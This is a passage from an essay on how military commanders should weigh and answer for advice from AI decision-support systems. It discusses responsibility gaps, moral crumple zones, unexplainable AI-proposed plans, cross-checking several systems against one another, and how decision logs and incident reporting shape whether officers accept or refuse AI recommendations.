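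Sparrow was writing about weapons that choose their own targets. With a decision-support system, a person approves the attack, but this only partly fills the responsibility gap if that person had no practical way to judge the advice. An approval after 20 seconds identifies who made the decision, but the officer knows little more about the target than before.

The anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish described a different danger in *Moral Crumple Zones* (2019). She argued that the human operator nearest to a highly automated system may absorb the blame for an accident, protecting the technology and the organisation behind it, much as a car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the people inside. Her cases include the Three Mile Island nuclear accident and the crash of Air France Flight 447. After both, attention centred on operators who had struggled to understand what automated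 systems were doing.

These arguments have opposite implications for acceptance. An officer who thinks nobody will be responsible has little reason to check advice, while one who expects to be the crumple zone has good reason to refuse it, or to demand so much evidence that it becomes too late to act on it. Zwald and colleagues found that the public blames operators less as autonomy rises, which counts somewhat against Elish, but an organisation looking for a culprit may assign blame differently.

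Critics of the idea of a responsibility gap reply that somebody always decided to use the system. *Delegated agency and moral responsibility in artificial intelligence* (2026) argues that responsibility belongs to those who design a system and those who delegate to it. Wood compares users of autonomous and opaque systems to dog handlers, who can't predict everything a dog will do but still answer for where and when it works. If the comparison holds, a system's unpredictability is a reason for more caution, and users who knew about it can't excuse themselves by saying they didn't know what the system might do.

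This reply seems right about moral responsibility, but it doesn't settle how to divide that responsibility in practice. A dog handler trains with the same animal for a long time, while a commander may get a new language model every month, chosen by someone in Washington. It would be fairer to hold the officials who field a system responsible for its known error rate, and the commander responsible for using it only where those errors are tolerable and for checking its recommendations as far as time allows. Officers could then rely on a good system without fearing blame for its hidden faults.

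### A good plan that nobody can explain

Responsibility is hardest to divide when a plan may be brilliant but nobody can explain why. Hill and Blair (2025), in *Alien Oracles*, introduce the problem with an example from the American Civil War. In 1863 Ulysses Grant planned to abandon his supply lines and attack Vicksburg from the rear. His subordinate William Sherman thought the plan reckless but carried it out, and it worked. Hill and Blair expect AI to propose plans that look just as wrong to a modern commander.

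They argue that the better and more original a machine's strategy is, the harder it will be to understand. Their example is a move that DeepMind's AlphaGo made against the Go champion Lee Sedol in 2016, which experts at first took for a mistake. The software may explain its plan, but the explanation may be plausible and still have little to do with how it reached the plan. A commander must then either act on a plan he or she doesn't understand, or refuse it and perhaps lose to an enemy with fewer scruples.

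Sherman was in an easier position than a commander given a plan by an AI. He knew Grant, had seen him fight and could argue with him, and Grant would have answered for a defeat. The commander with the AI's plan has the same doubts as Sherman but must also answer for the result. Go is also a poor guide to war, because AlphaGo had played an enormous number of games with a clear winner, and no army has comparable experience of war.

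Leaders seem to hesitate when they must answer for deaths. Hill and Blair cite a 2024 Carnegie Endowment simulation of a crisis over Taiwan, in which leaders were slow to act on AI recommendations because they wanted to question the logic. They treat the delay as a drawback, but it might be the most useful thing a leader could do in a crisis between nuclear powers.

The law also limits how much a commander can take on trust. To judge whether expected civilian deaths are excessive, the commander must know what military advantage the attack should bring. An unexplained prediction that the attack will help is not enough to weigh against twenty lives. An unexplained plan to move fuel by an odd route raises no such problem, so a commander could reasonably try the route and refuse the strike even if the same software proposed both.

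Instead of explanations, Hill and Blair propose checking one AI against others, much as artillery crews compare independent calculations before firing. A plan would reach the commander if several independently developed systems agreed, and disagreement would bring in a human to investigate. Suppose that three systems each answer a yes-or-no question correctly 70% of the time, and that their errors are independent:

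all three right = 0.7³ ≈ 34%

all three wrong = 0.3³ ≈ 3%

When all three systems agree, they are right about 93% of the time, so a commander would have a much better reason to accept the answer. But they would disagree in 63% of cases, and humans would have to review each one. Their independence is also doubtful, because three systems that read the same outdated record listing a school as a naval base would all make the same mistake.

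Requiring the systems to agree could also filter out the plans that Hill and Blair want. If each system independently had a 30% chance of proposing something as unusual as Grant's march, all three would propose it only about 3% of the time. Once one system proposes a plan, it would be better to have the others look for ways to defeat it than to wait for them to propose it too. An officer could then tell an inquiry which tests the plan had passed, even without being able to explain how the software produced it.

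### Logs, incident reports and second signatures

Most proposals for making commanders answerable involve better records. Mackiewicz (2026), in *AI, Human Judgment, And Decision Reliability In High‑Tempo Military Operations*, recommends reports on where AI choices worked or failed, and independent boards to investigate every AI-related failure. How officers behave will depend on the details of these measures.

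A decision log can easily push commanders towards acceptance. Suppose an officer handles 60 recommendations in a shift and can accept each with a click, but must spend three minutes explaining a refusal in writing. Refusing 15 takes 45 minutes and creates 15 documents that could look bad later, while the 45 acceptances need no defence. The software could instead pick six decisions at random, whether acceptances or refusals, and ask for reasons. That would take 18 minutes and would not favour either answer.

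The officer should give the reasons for a decision before anyone knows the result, and the log should preserve what was on the screen when the officer decided. Otherwise an inquiry may judge a sensible refusal by the attack that followed it. Reviewers from outside the officer's chain of command would also help, because the officer could not simply write what a particular general wanted to read.

A box labelled "I have verified this target" would probably do little. In another experiment, Skitka tested ways to stop people following wrong instructions from the automated aid. Adding the word "Verify" to each instruction had no effect. Students given the usual training followed an average of 3.8 of the six wrong instructions. Those told they must verify followed 3.3, not a significant improvement, and those taught about automation bias followed 2.6. The training did not reduce errors of omission.

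Adding a second person did not help in that experiment either, as two-person crews made about as many errors as people working alone. The second person also had arithmetic problems to do, so a reviewer with no other task might perform better. Still, an army should not assume that everyone who signs off on a decision has checked it. Cummings recommends involving as few people as possible in a decision, because people make less effort when they share a task. The crews' results do not support that advice, but they are a reason to find out what each signatory looks at.

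Incident reporting is more likely to help commanders both accept good advice and reject bad advice. If units kept the records of flaws and mistakes that CSET recommends, a commander could see, for example, that a system was usually right about vehicles and often wrong about buildings, and would know which advice to check. But people will hide their mistakes if reporting them leads to punishment. American civil aviation addresses this by generally waiving penalties for pilots who promptly report an inadvertent violation, and the US military keeps its safety investigations separate from disciplinary ones.

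Reports that cover only failures could also make officers too wary. Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey found in 2015 that people who had watched an algorithm make mistakes often preferred a human forecaster, even when the algorithm had done better. Incident reports should therefore include the number of times the system was right and the human error rate for the same task. They should also cover good advice that officers refused. Those cases seldom lead to an accident, so a review board that waits for failures would mostly see cases in which officers trusted the software too much.
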